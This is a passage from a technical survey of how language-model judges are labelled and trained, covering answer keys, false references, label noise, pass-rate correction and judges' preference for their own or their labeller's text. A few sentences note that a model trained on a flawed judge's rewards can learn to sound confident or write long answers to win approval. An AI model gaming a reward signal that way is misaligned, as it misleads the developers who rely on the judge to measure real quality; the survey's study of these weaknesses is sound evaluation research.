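On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, it graded responses barely better than chance without a reference. With a human-written reference, its kappa on the same responses rose to 0.81. The margins of error are wide, at about 0.14 either way for both kappas, but the difference between the kappas is much larger. The "yes" and "no" rows cover different responses, with different proportions of right and wrong answers, so it's safer to compare figures within a row, where only the reference changes.

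A judge's own answer is little use as a reference on questions the judge can't answer, because the reference contains the judge's mistake. In a second test, the judges had to choose between one right and one wrong response. Using GPT-4o's own answers as references lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer, and raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could.

If the labeller can already answer nearly every question in the dataset, the answer key makes its labels only modestly more accurate. On questions it would get wrong, the accuracy of its labels depends mostly on the key. This matters because developers most need labels on hard questions.

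The design somewhat favours the human-written references. The human graders saw the same references and had instructions to treat them as correct, so a judge that followed a debatable reference would agree with graders who had followed it too. This is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.16 to 0.81, but it may have enlarged the smaller gaps. The judges also all date from 2024, and a current model could answer more of the questions unaided.

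### Expert, model-written, random and wrong references

Does a reference have to come from a person? Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, since only those had a correct GPT-4o answer to use. These are the kappas across all five judges:

| Reference | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed correct by people | 0.61 |
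| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error for human-written references and confirmed model-written ones overlap, so the study doesn't establish that the human-written ones are better. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that whether a reference is correct matters more than who wrote it, and that checking a model's answers is enough. Checking answers instead of writing them could save some of the roughly one hour per question that experts spent on the study's references.

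An unrelated reference did no measurable harm, presumably because the judges could tell that it belonged to another question. The wrong references, which kept the style of the originals but changed the final answer, made the judges perform much worse than they would have with no reference. Most of the extra errors were false rejections, as one would expect if a judge compares a right answer with a wrong key.

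Answer keys can also be wrong by accident. The standard MT-Bench procedure gives the judge reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got 0, and concluded that the points lie on a line. A labeller that follows this key will accept "there is no triangle" and reject the correct answer.

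Expert-written references contain errors too. One of the finance references divides 183,160,000 by 550,750,000 and gives 33.24%, but the correct result is 33.26%. The error is harmless if the grading rule accepts 33%, as the reference does. But a labeller told to match two decimal places would reject the correct figure.

### Does the labeller follow the key?

A correct key only helps if the labeller uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen judges by replacing correct keys with false ones. They used about 3,450 questions from four public datasets covering general knowledge, science and facts that change over time.

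Lee and colleagues made two main kinds of false key. A random swap replaces the correct answer with another question's answer of the same type, such as a person or a number. One such swap changed Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer, for example that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. For each question, the judge graded one answer that matched the key and one that didn't. The researchers counted a verdict as correct if it followed the key, whether the key was true or false.

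These are the results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy with the true key | Accuracy with the false key | Accepts the answer that matches the false key | Rejects the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
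| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o's 49.8% is about what guessing would produce, but the last two columns show that it rejected nearly everything. In effect, it required an answer to be both true and a match for the key, so it usually rejected the true answer, which didn't match, and the matching answer, which wasn't true. Qwen 2.5 72B instead accepted the true answer against the key in 77% of cases.

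Several results suggest that the judge's own knowledge is what overrides the key:

- For questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original key, the researchers made the judge's answer the new key. Accuracy then stayed almost the same, so the judges could apply a changed key when it agreed with what they would have answered.
- False keys that named a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, caused larger drops than false keys that named an obscure one.
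- Judges deviated more from the key on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, where a model's knowledge is presumably weaker.

The researchers also read 50 explanations from cases where GPT-4o reached the right verdict without step-by-step reasoning but the wrong one with it. In all 50, GPT-4o appealed to its own knowledge. In the Mowgli example, it noted that the reference was incorrect and then marked the matching answer wrong. Because the researchers chose only cases where reasoning did harm, the 50 explanations show how the failure happens but not how often it occurs.

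Better instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2 points, although it reduced the drop for plausible swaps from 22.0 points to 17.8. Krumdick and colleagues also saw GPT-4o overrule wrong references, even though they told it that the reference is always correct.

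Random swaps exaggerate the practical problem, because a real error in a key is usually a near miss, such as a mistyped digit or last year's figure, and so is more like a plausible swap. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o still scored 77.1% on SciQ and between 83.9% and 89.6% on the other three datasets. When the key is correct and matches the answer the labeller would have given, the labeller has nothing to override, which is why GPT-4o could label the xVerify training data successfully.

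Within the older model families they tested, Lee and colleagues are right that the weakness persists as models get larger, but their figures for GPT-5 suggest that newer models have mostly overcome it. On SciQ, GPT-5 lost 2.3 points with random swaps and 1.3 with plausible ones. Training models to reason at length may partly explain this. With false keys, the standard version of Qwen3-30B scored 49.3% and the reasoning version 85.2%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much less, from 54.7% to 58.3%.

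### Outdated, disputed and incomplete keys

A labeller may be right to override a key that someone mistyped, but it is wrong to do so when the key reflects a fact that changed after the labeller was trained. For example, if a company restates last year's capital expenditure and the developer updates the key, a labeller that learned the old figure may reject answers that give the new one. This is probably less of a risk for share prices or office-holders than for a published figure that seemed final, because judges follow the key more readily on fast-changing facts.

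On a disputed question, the answer key records the developer's choice of convention, such as which cells count as single-junction or which accounting definition to use. A labeller that applies a different convention is labelling the answer to a different question, and no one can tell this from a bare "right" or "wrong".

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made the opposite mistake of following a wrong key. The models marked 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. Official solutions brought the models' marks closer to those of human markers. False solutions made the marks less accurate, but the models still ranked the answers in much the same order as people did.

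Together with the GPT-5 result, this suggests that the quality of the key matters more with a current labeller than it did with GPT-4o. GPT-4o rejected some false answers even when they matched the key, which accidentally kept them from being labelled "right". A labeller that follows the key loses that safeguard. A more reliable one would be to have the labeller follow the key but separately flag any key that looks wrong, so that a person can check it. CompassVerifier's "invalid" label does something similar for faulty questions.

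Incomplete keys are more common than wrong ones in general-knowledge datasets. A key may list only one of a person's two names, or leave out an equally valid answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured the effect on a public dataset already labelled using reference answers. Two people independently looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the references, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct are wrong.

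Models that grade from the same references have the same imbalance. In an earlier set of 624 answers, a judge given only the references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, mostly because the references were incomplete. A judge trained on such labels could easily learn that an unfamiliar wording or an unlisted answer is wrong.

Feng and colleagues' grader therefore normally accepts an answer that matches a reference, but consults a short factual note if the answer doesn't match. A model compiles the note from Wikipedia, using only the question to search, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence what the search finds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grader's average error on right answers was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for a yes-or-no judge that had only the references. Its average error on wrong answers was higher than the judge's, at 0.073 compared with 0.027. That is a good trade-off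 if the key is a short list of names, but it would make less sense for a figure from a company filing, where an answer that doesn't match is usually wrong.

An easier remedy is to write down more of the acceptable answers. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of AI agents that use websites, can give its judge a list of reference answers. The judge compares the agent's answer with each reference in a separate call and accepts it if any one matches. This works when someone can list all the acceptable answers in advance.

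### Tasks with several good answers

Some tasks, such as summarizing an article or replying to an awkward email, have too many good answers to list. The reference is only one of them, and another answer may differ from it completely and still be better.

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples still help. They used 1,385 pairs of replies to tasks that included summarising, rewriting and following detailed instructions. People had already chosen the better reply in each pair, and the judges had to pick the same one. GPT-4o wrote a reference for most of the pairs. The researchers compared a prompt without a reference with two that used one. The first described the reference as an example of a successful reply and told the judge to check facts against it. The second told the judge to pick the reply more similar to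 the reference.

| How the judge used the reference | Average of 11 open-weight judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| As an example of a good reply | 79.1% | 87.6% |
| As a text to match | 77.7% | 84.6% |

The open-weight judges gained 5.4 points from the example. Weak judges gained most. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B only moved from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B lost a point. GPT-4o gained little from its own references, which makes sense because it could have produced the same content while grading. It did worse with the matching prompt than with no reference. A strong judge can often see that the reply less similar to the reference is better, but the matching prompt instructs it to ignore that.

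The instructions mattered almost as much as the reference. Two prompts from earlier research supplied the same references with less guidance on how to use them, and the open-weight judges scored only 74.0% and 74.8%. However, the best prompt discourages content that goes beyond the reference, which could penalise a reply for including a useful point missing from GPT-4o's reference.

Better references helped strong judges slightly. An expert rewrote the references for 23 difficult cases without seeing the replies, and GPT-4o's accuracy on that dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more pairs out of 319. The researchers had picked cases that GPT-4o got wrong, so chance might explain some of its improvement, but GPT-4.1 improved by a similar amount.

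Several references are slightly better than one when judges compare the replies once with each reference and take a majority vote. Three references added 0.8 points this way, and five added 0.9. Putting three references into a single prompt worked less well than using one.

Shi and colleagues also used the method to produce training labels. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions for about $40. A small model then wrote five replies to each instruction and judged all ten possible pairs, making 600,000 comparisons in total, and the researchers trained it to prefer its best reply to its worst. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, the version based on Llama-3-8B scored 73.1 when trained on judgements made with the references and 67.5 when trained on judgements made without them. It scored only 56.4 when a formula had instead rated the replies by the words they shared with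 the reference. GPT-4 grades this benchmark, so the scores partly reflect its preferences.

The benefit was clearest for coding and mathematics, where a reference is most like an answer key. For one of the two models the researchers trained, the benefit was much smaller on creative tasks. They also left brainstorming and open-ended questions out of their test of the judges, partly because people's preferences there are more subjective. So the study gives good evidence that a reference helps when people largely agree on which reply is better, but little evidence about tasks where they don't.

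For long reports, a reference can serve as a fixed point on the scoring scale. *QUEST* (2026) trains AI agents to research a topic and write a report. Its judge scores the new report and the reference report separately against the same rubric, so the new report can beat the reference even if it is structured differently. When the developers removed the reference in an early test, about half of the reports scored close to the maximum, leaving little room to distinguish good reports from very good ones.

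A judge with a fixed point may still be unable to rank the answers. Yeadon and colleagues had models mark 55 scripts of five physics essays each. Without examples, the models marked more harshly than people did. Adding sample essays with known marks brought the models' average close to the human average, but their ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking. Labels like these would pass a comparison of averages, but a judge trained on them would learn almost nothing about which essay is better. Human marks for essays are also imperfect, so some of the disagreement may come from the human markers.

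## How labelling errors pass into the trained judge

A trained judge learns patterns from thousands of labels rather than copying each mistake, so the damage from labelling errors depends on whether they form a pattern. Random errors, such as occasionally misreading an answer, teach the judge very little. But the judge can learn to repeat systematic errors, such as regularly accepting long answers with a wrong result.

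### What random errors cost

Suppose a labeller flips 20% of its right-or-wrong labels at random. Right and wrong answers both still get the correct label 80% of the time, so a judge that learns the most common label for each kind of answer will learn the correct verdicts.

More generally, let $\eta$ be the probability that a certain kind of answer is right, and $\rho$ the share of labels flipped. The probability that such an answer gets the label "right" is

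$$\tilde{\eta} = (1-\rho)\,\eta + \rho\,(1-\eta) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\rho)\left(\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\rho$ is below one half, $\tilde{\eta}$ is above one half exactly when $\eta$ is, so the best possible judge is the same with or without the flips. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) describes this result as holding up to a flip rate of one half.

Flipped labels make the pattern fainter, so the judge needs more training data to learn it. In *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024), the worst-case error from having only $n$ training examples grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the flip rate, and falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping that error constant therefore takes $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many labels, which is 1.2 times as many at a flip rate of 5%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

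Flips also pull the judge's probabilities towards the middle. With 20% flips, an answer that is certainly right gets the label "right" only 80% of the time, so a judge that has learned the labels well will give it a probability of 0.8. This makes no difference if the cut-off is 0.5, but a developer who accepts only answers scored above 0.9 would accept none.

The result assumes that the judge is flexible enough to represent the best rule and that training finds it, but neither is guaranteed. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a proof that some standard training methods can produce classifiers little better than guessing, even when labels are flipped purely at random.

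It also assumes that right and wrong answers are equally likely to be mislabelled. If the labeller wrongly accepts 30% of wrong answers but wrongly rejects only 10% of right ones, a kind of answer that is right 40% of the time gets the label "right" in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of cases. The judge then learns to accept it although it is usually wrong. This matters little when the judge has an answer key, because few answers are then close calls, but it matters more when the judge has to guess.

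### The same 5% in one kind of answer

Labellers find some topics and styles harder than others, so the assumption most likely to fail is that every answer has the same chance of a wrong label. Uneven error rates aren't always harmful, because the most common label can still be correct for every kind of answer. They become harmful when the error rate for some recognisable kind of answer reaches one half.

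Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are long and contain several intermediate results, and suppose that 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong:

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors only in long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the 100 long answers | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong labels among the other 900 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong labels overall | 5% | 5% |

When the errors are spread evenly, 95% of the labels are correct for both long and short answers, and a judge with enough data can learn to grade both. When the errors are concentrated in long answers, half the labels on those answers are wrong. If the labeller guessed, its labels contain no information about which long answers are right. If half of the long answers are right and the labeller marked all 100 as right, the labels are consistent, and the judge learns from them that long answers are right. It will then accept every wrong long answer, probably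 with high confidence.

More data from the same labeller doesn't help, since 10,000 answers would include 500 errors of the same kind. The judge's overall error rate also depends on how common long answers are. A judge that accepts every long answer misjudges 5% of the original answers. If it is used to reward a model that learns to write long answers 40% of the time, and half of those are still right, it will misjudge 20% of the model's answers.

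### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested both kinds of error on Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters. Laya picks one of several options for a message, such as which department should handle it. It is a small classifier trained on model-made labels, much like BERT-as-a-Judge, though it isn't a judge. They replaced some of its 2,818 training labels, either with a random wrong option or always with the option most easily confused with the right one, and left the test labels unchanged.

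| Training labels | Accuracy on 1,065 test items |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.9% |
| 10% wrong at random | 86.7% |
| 20% wrong at random | 83.5% |
| 40% wrong at random | 78.1% |
| 20% wrong, always the confusable option | 79.4% |

When 20% of the labels were wrong, concentrated errors reduced accuracy by more than twice as much as random ones. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with random errors was as useful as about 1,100 unaltered examples, and the set with concentrated errors as useful as only about 455. The same rate of random errors reduced accuracy by 3.4 points with the full set and by 5.6 points with half the examples. Khan and Misri trained only once on each altered set, so the exact figures are uncertain.

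Real labelling errors seem to fall between the two kinds. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) finds that language models tend to confuse related categories. When Khan and Misri had a second model label their test items, it chose the confusable option in 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-option questions (48%), compared with the 27% expected by chance. A right-or-wrong label can be wrong in only one way, so errors can cluster only by the kind of answer being labelled.

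A study closer to grading gives a less clear result. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document. With human-verified training labels, its accuracy was 72.7%. With 15% of the labels flipped at random, it was 73.2%, and with 15% replaced by the labels of dissenting annotators, it was 68.4% or 69.8%, depending on how the researchers chose them. These accuracy figures fit the theory. But all three kinds of error lowered F1, which measures how well the model catches unfaithful answers without raising false alarms, by about the same amount, and the researchers found no significant difference between random errors and those that depend on the answer.

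### Can a judge be more accurate than its labeller?

A judge can become more accurate than its labeller if the labeller's errors are random enough to average out in training. With 40% random errors, about 61% of Laya's training labels were correct, yet it answered 78.1% of the test items correctly. Part of that accuracy came from earlier training, since Laya scored 69.4% before training on these labels.

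*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives a condition for this kind of success. For every true category, the labeller must choose the correct label more often than any one wrong label, by some margin. For a judge that marks answers right or wrong, this means the labeller must correctly label well over half of the right answers and well over half of the wrong ones. Accuracy averaged over all answers can hide a failure on either group, just as it can hide a failure on long answers.

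The faithfulness study also trained its 7-billion-parameter model on a commercial model's labels, which were 74.9% accurate. The trained model reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 72.7% when it was trained on human-verified labels. About half of the 4.8-point gap between the trained model and the commercial labels therefore came from errors in the labels, and half from the model's own limitations.

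A judge that shares its labeller's errors can score highly if the test labels come from that labeller. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a commercial model that used the labeller's prompt with three examples added. It scored 93.0% against the labeller's verdicts and 73.8% against human verdicts.

### Keyed labels for a judge without a key

The labeller often has an answer key that the trained judge won't have. A developer may train the judge on questions with known answers, then use it on questions nobody has answered yet. The judge can then learn the wrong thing even from almost perfect labels, because it isn't given the answer key used to produce them.

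A judge without an answer key can work out the answer itself if it is capable enough. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that it must, in effect, do so. For example, a judge might accept an answer to a four-option question only if it matches its own. If the judge solves 70% of such questions and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options, it accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it solves only 25%, it accepts 25% of both, so its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

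When the judge can't solve a question, training still rewards it for using any feature that predicts the label. For example, wrong answers may be longer or more hesitant, or come mostly from difficult topics. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and signs of confidence among the surface features that models trained to score answers commonly pick up. A judge that relies on such features can do reasonably well on a test set with the same patterns, but it will accept a confident wrong answer, and a model trained on its rewards can learn to sound confident.

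*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) checked this kind of labelling against human labels, although its aim was to predict whether a model's reasoning would succeed, not to build a judge. Llama-3.1-8B attempted problems from three mathematics datasets, and GPT-4o mini labelled 10,000 solutions from each by comparing them with reference answers. People then used the reference answers to label a test set of 1,000 solutions per dataset. They agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% of the solutions to multiple-choice algebra problems, 94.8% of those to Chinese school problems and 93.4% of those to olympiad problems.

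The researchers trained two kinds of predictor on these labels, and neither had the reference answer. One was BERT, a small language model that reads only text, and the other was a small network that reads Llama's internal activations. Half the solutions were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

| Problems | BERT, question only | BERT, full solution | Activations, full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
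| Algebra | 53.5% | 50.6% | 69.4% |
| Chinese school | 66.2% | 62.4% | 70.9% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 66.9% | 75.9% |

Wrong labels can't explain these low scores, since a predictor that reproduced GPT-4o mini's verdicts would have scored between 90.9% and 94.8%. BERT did slightly worse with the question and solution than with the question alone, so it had probably learned which questions Llama tends to get wrong rather than how to check a solution.

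On algebra solutions by a second model, Mistral-7B, BERT improved from 60.1% with the question alone to 71.8% with the full solution. Afzal and colleagues suggest that it may have used phrases that often appeared in failed solutions, such as remarks that the answer options seem to contain a mistake. A judge that relies on this cue would also reject a solution that correctly points out a faulty question. GPT-4o mini made the test labels for Mistral too, so this result doesn't show how well BERT would have agreed with people.

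BERT is an old, weak model, and a current one could solve many of these problems. Still, in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Qwen3.6 without the key scored a right answer above a wrong one 87.1% of the time on competition mathematics, while the 3-billion-parameter CompassVerifier with the key did so 98.3% of the time. The two models used different scoring methods, so the gap isn't due to the key alone.

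The simplest remedy is to give the trained judge the key whenever one exists. When there won't be one, the training examples should contain only what the judge can work out from its own input. This matters especially if the judge learns to write reasons. A labeller with the key may write "the correct expense is $7,875, so this is wrong", and a judge trained to imitate such reasons may make up a figure, present it as correct, and reject answers that differ from it.

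Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, avoid this by having the labeller score two replies separately, without knowing which one the dataset marked as better. The researchers then discarded the pairs on which the labeller's scores disagreed with the dataset, and kept 30,310 of 41,388. The same method would work with an answer key used only to discard wrong verdicts, but it removes most of the questions that the labeller can't solve.

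*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to use a reference rubric in training without copying it into the examples. The judge first writes an evaluation without seeing the rubric. The same model then reviews that evaluation with the rubric, and training gives more weight to the parts the rubric supports.

### New questions and newer models

Judges that are given an answer key seem to work fairly well on new material, as the xVerify judges did, presumably because comparing two answers is a similar task in most subjects. Judges without a key work less well on new material.

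Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model, without seeing the answer key. Some judges were trained on answers from weaker models, which solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems in one attempt, and others on answers from stronger models, which solved 42–50%. On these problems, every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse when it graded the stronger models. Retraining on the stronger models' answers consistently helped, so the outdated training data was part of the problem, though strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did only slightly worse, and sometimes better, when they graded the weaker models.

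All the judges were also somewhat less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. One likely explanation is that a judge partly memorises the correct answers to its training questions, which helps it grade answers to those questions only. A developer who tests a judge on new answers to its training questions would therefore overestimate how well it grades answers to new questions.

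### Correcting the pass rate a judge reports

A judge's errors also distort the share of answers that it marks right. Let $\theta$ be the true share of right answers, $r$ the false rejection rate and $a$ the false acceptance rate. The pass rate $p$ that the judge reports is, on average,

$$p = \theta\,(1-r) + (1-\theta)\,a$$

The first term is the share of all answers that are right and that the judge accepts, and the second is the share that are wrong and that it accepts. When Qwen3-14B graded the solar-cell answers with the key, $r$ was 16.6% and $a$ was 10.3%, and 20.4% of the answers were right. The formula gives 0.204 × 0.834 + 0.796 × 0.103, or 25.2%.

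Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the same judge can overstate one model's accuracy and understate another's. If a judge accepts a fraction $a$ = 30% of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $r$ = 10% of correct ones, a model that is right half the time appears to score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to score 84%. The two errors cancel out only when the model's true accuracy is $a/(a+r)$, which is 75% here. They also shrink the measured gap between the two models from 40 points to 24.

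Solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-a}{1-r-a}$$

For Qwen3-14B, this is (0.252 − 0.103) / (1 − 0.166 − 0.103) = 0.149 / 0.731, or 20.4% again. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction fails when the judge is little better than chance. If $r$ and $a$ add up to 100%, the denominator is zero and the reported rate contains no information about the true one. A small denominator magnifies any error in the estimated rates. Without the key, Qwen3-14B had $r$ = 41.1% and $a$ = 45.7%, which leaves a denominator of 0.132. If a developer estimated the false acceptance rate two points too high or too low, the corrected accuracy would be 6% or 31% instead of 20%. With the key, the same errors would give 18% or 23%.

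An error rate estimated from a small human-labelled sample can easily be off by two points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction when GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of review comments were similar. The researchers estimated the model's false acceptance rate from 3 errors in 94 pairs, which is about 3% but compatible with anything from 1% to 9%. They applied the correction to 65,704 pairs and noted that this assumes the error rates are constant across all pairs.

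The judge's error rates also have to come from human labels. If a developer measures them against the labeller's verdicts, the formula gives the pass rate the labeller would have reported, with the labeller's errors still in it.

Even good estimates of a judge's error rates can mislead if they come from different answers than the ones being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. Mistral Large hardly distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (a denominator of 0.09 in the correction), but did better on Qwen's (0.38).

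Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident but wrong result, but left a range from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the accuracy in a human-labelled sample of each model's answers and gives the judge's grades less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model's answers before deciding whether one correction works for both.

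## The labeller's preference for text like its own

Wrong labels do the most harm when they cluster in one recognisable kind of answer, such as answers in the labeller's own style. Strong commercial models wrote many of the answers in popular grading datasets, and many smaller models were trained on their output. If the labeller is too lenient with such answers, the trained judge can learn the same bias.

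### Three biases that are easy to confuse

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above its quality. Teacher preference bias is a trained judge's undue preference for text written by the model that labelled its training data. Preference leakage is the inflated score that a judge gives to a model trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. Here is one example of each:

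| Bias | Who wrote the favoured answer | Who labelled the judge's training data | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | GPT-4 | No one (no judge was trained) | GPT-4 |
| Teacher preference bias | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | A small Mistral model trained on GPT-4's labels |
| Preference leakage | A small Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers | No one (no judge was trained) | GPT-4o |

The biases can also combine. A judge trained on GPT-4o's labels may favour a chatbot that learned from GPT-4o's answers over one that didn't, even though neither the judge's developer nor the chatbot's developer intended this.

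### Is it vanity or a missed mistake?

A model that prefers its own answers may simply have written the better ones, so researchers need an independent standard of quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a unit test for a piece of code. They looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and divided two false acceptance rates:

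$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{rate on the judge's own answers}}{\text{average rate on answers by unrelated models}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient with all models. On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from the same family, had a ratio of 6, and the other ten judges ranged from 0.8 to 2.2. On the simpler instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

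GPT-5's ratio could come from missing the same bugs twice rather than from a preference for its own style. If GPT-5 missed a bug while writing a program, it will probably miss it again while grading that program, but it may easily spot a bug in another model's program. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) checked earlier findings of self-preference against a baseline for the judge's general quality, and only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant.

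The cause makes little difference to the trained judge, since the wrong labels are on the labeller's own answers either way. But it matters for the remedy. An answer key can reveal a mistake that the labeller missed, but a preference for a certain style can still affect the labels wherever the key leaves room for judgement.

Open-ended tasks leave more room for self-preference. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. Not every model favoured itself, and Llama 4 Maverick judged its own failures more harshly than those of unrelated models. The standard of quality was a majority vote of five models, including Maverick, so these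 figures are less reliable than the ones for code.

Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this bias, because a judge can respond to the text itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. The bias was slightly smaller when the judges could see who had written each answer.

### The same judge with two labellers

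In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained judge picks up its labeller's preferences. They trained Mistral-7B separately on labels from GPT-4 and labels from GPT-3.5.

The researchers used two existing training sets of answer pairs, where each pair comes with GPT-4's choice and its written reasons. One was the set behind Auto-J, and the other was a sample of 2,000 pairs from Preference Collection, a dataset from the makers of Prometheus. Both sets include answers that GPT-4 wrote, so its preference for its own text could have affected the labels. The researchers then collected GPT-3.5's choices and reasons for the same pairs.

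The main test used the OffsetBias dataset. In each pair, GPT-4 had written the worse answer, following instructions to go off topic, include factual errors or leave something out, and another model had written the better one. A judge that favours GPT-4's writing too much will pick the worse answer, so low accuracy suggests bias.

| Training set | Pairs used for training | Accuracy with GPT-3.5's labels | Accuracy with GPT-4's labels |
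|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | All | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| Auto-J | Only those where both labellers chose the same answer | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection | All | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Preference Collection | Only those where both labellers chose the same answer | 32.0% | 24.7% |

With all pairs, the judge trained on GPT-4's labels was 8.7 points less accurate on one training set and 6.1 points less accurate on the other. But on two ordinary tests against human preferences, it was between 0.5 and 5.3 points more accurate than the judge trained on GPT-3.5's labels. A developer who ran only the ordinary tests would choose GPT-4 as the labeller and miss the problem.

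The gaps between the accuracy figures are more informative than the figures themselves. Guessing would score 50%, but Mistral-7B scored only 32.2% before any of this training, so GPT-4's labels explain only part of the failure. The deliberately bad answers are fluent and detailed, and many judges are misled by this. The test also can't fully separate a preference for GPT-4's text from a preference for long, polished text by anyone, because GPT-4 wrote all the bad answers. Either preference would cause problems for a developer who uses such a judge to reward a model.

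### Written reasons carry the bias too

The rows with agreed choices are a control, because both labellers chose the same answer and the two versions of the training data differ only in the written reasons. The gap between the judges remained, at 5.0 points for Auto-J and 7.3 for Preference Collection, so some of the bias must come from GPT-4's reasons.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the labels contribute, because the gap is smaller when the labels are the same. The gap did shrink for Auto-J, from 8.7 points to 5.0, but it grew slightly for Preference Collection, from 6.1 to 7.3. The researchers report no margins of error for these accuracies, so the evidence about the reasons is more convincing than the evidence about the labels.

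Their examples suggest how reasons can mislead a judge. In one pair from the Auto-J data, GPT-4 preferred the more elaborate of two replies and praised its citations, although it named no source. A judge trained on such reasons learns to look for richness and depth. In the test, the trained judge compared two replies to a request for two persuasive essay topics. One reply gave two topics, and the other gave two themes for a classroom debate, each with arguments for and against. The judge chose the debate themes, citing their vividness and depth of knowledge, and wrote that they followed the request more closely.

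A judge that only returns a verdict, such as BERT-as-a-Judge, never trains on the labeller's reasons, so it can learn the labeller's bias only from the labels.

### AGDe-Judge

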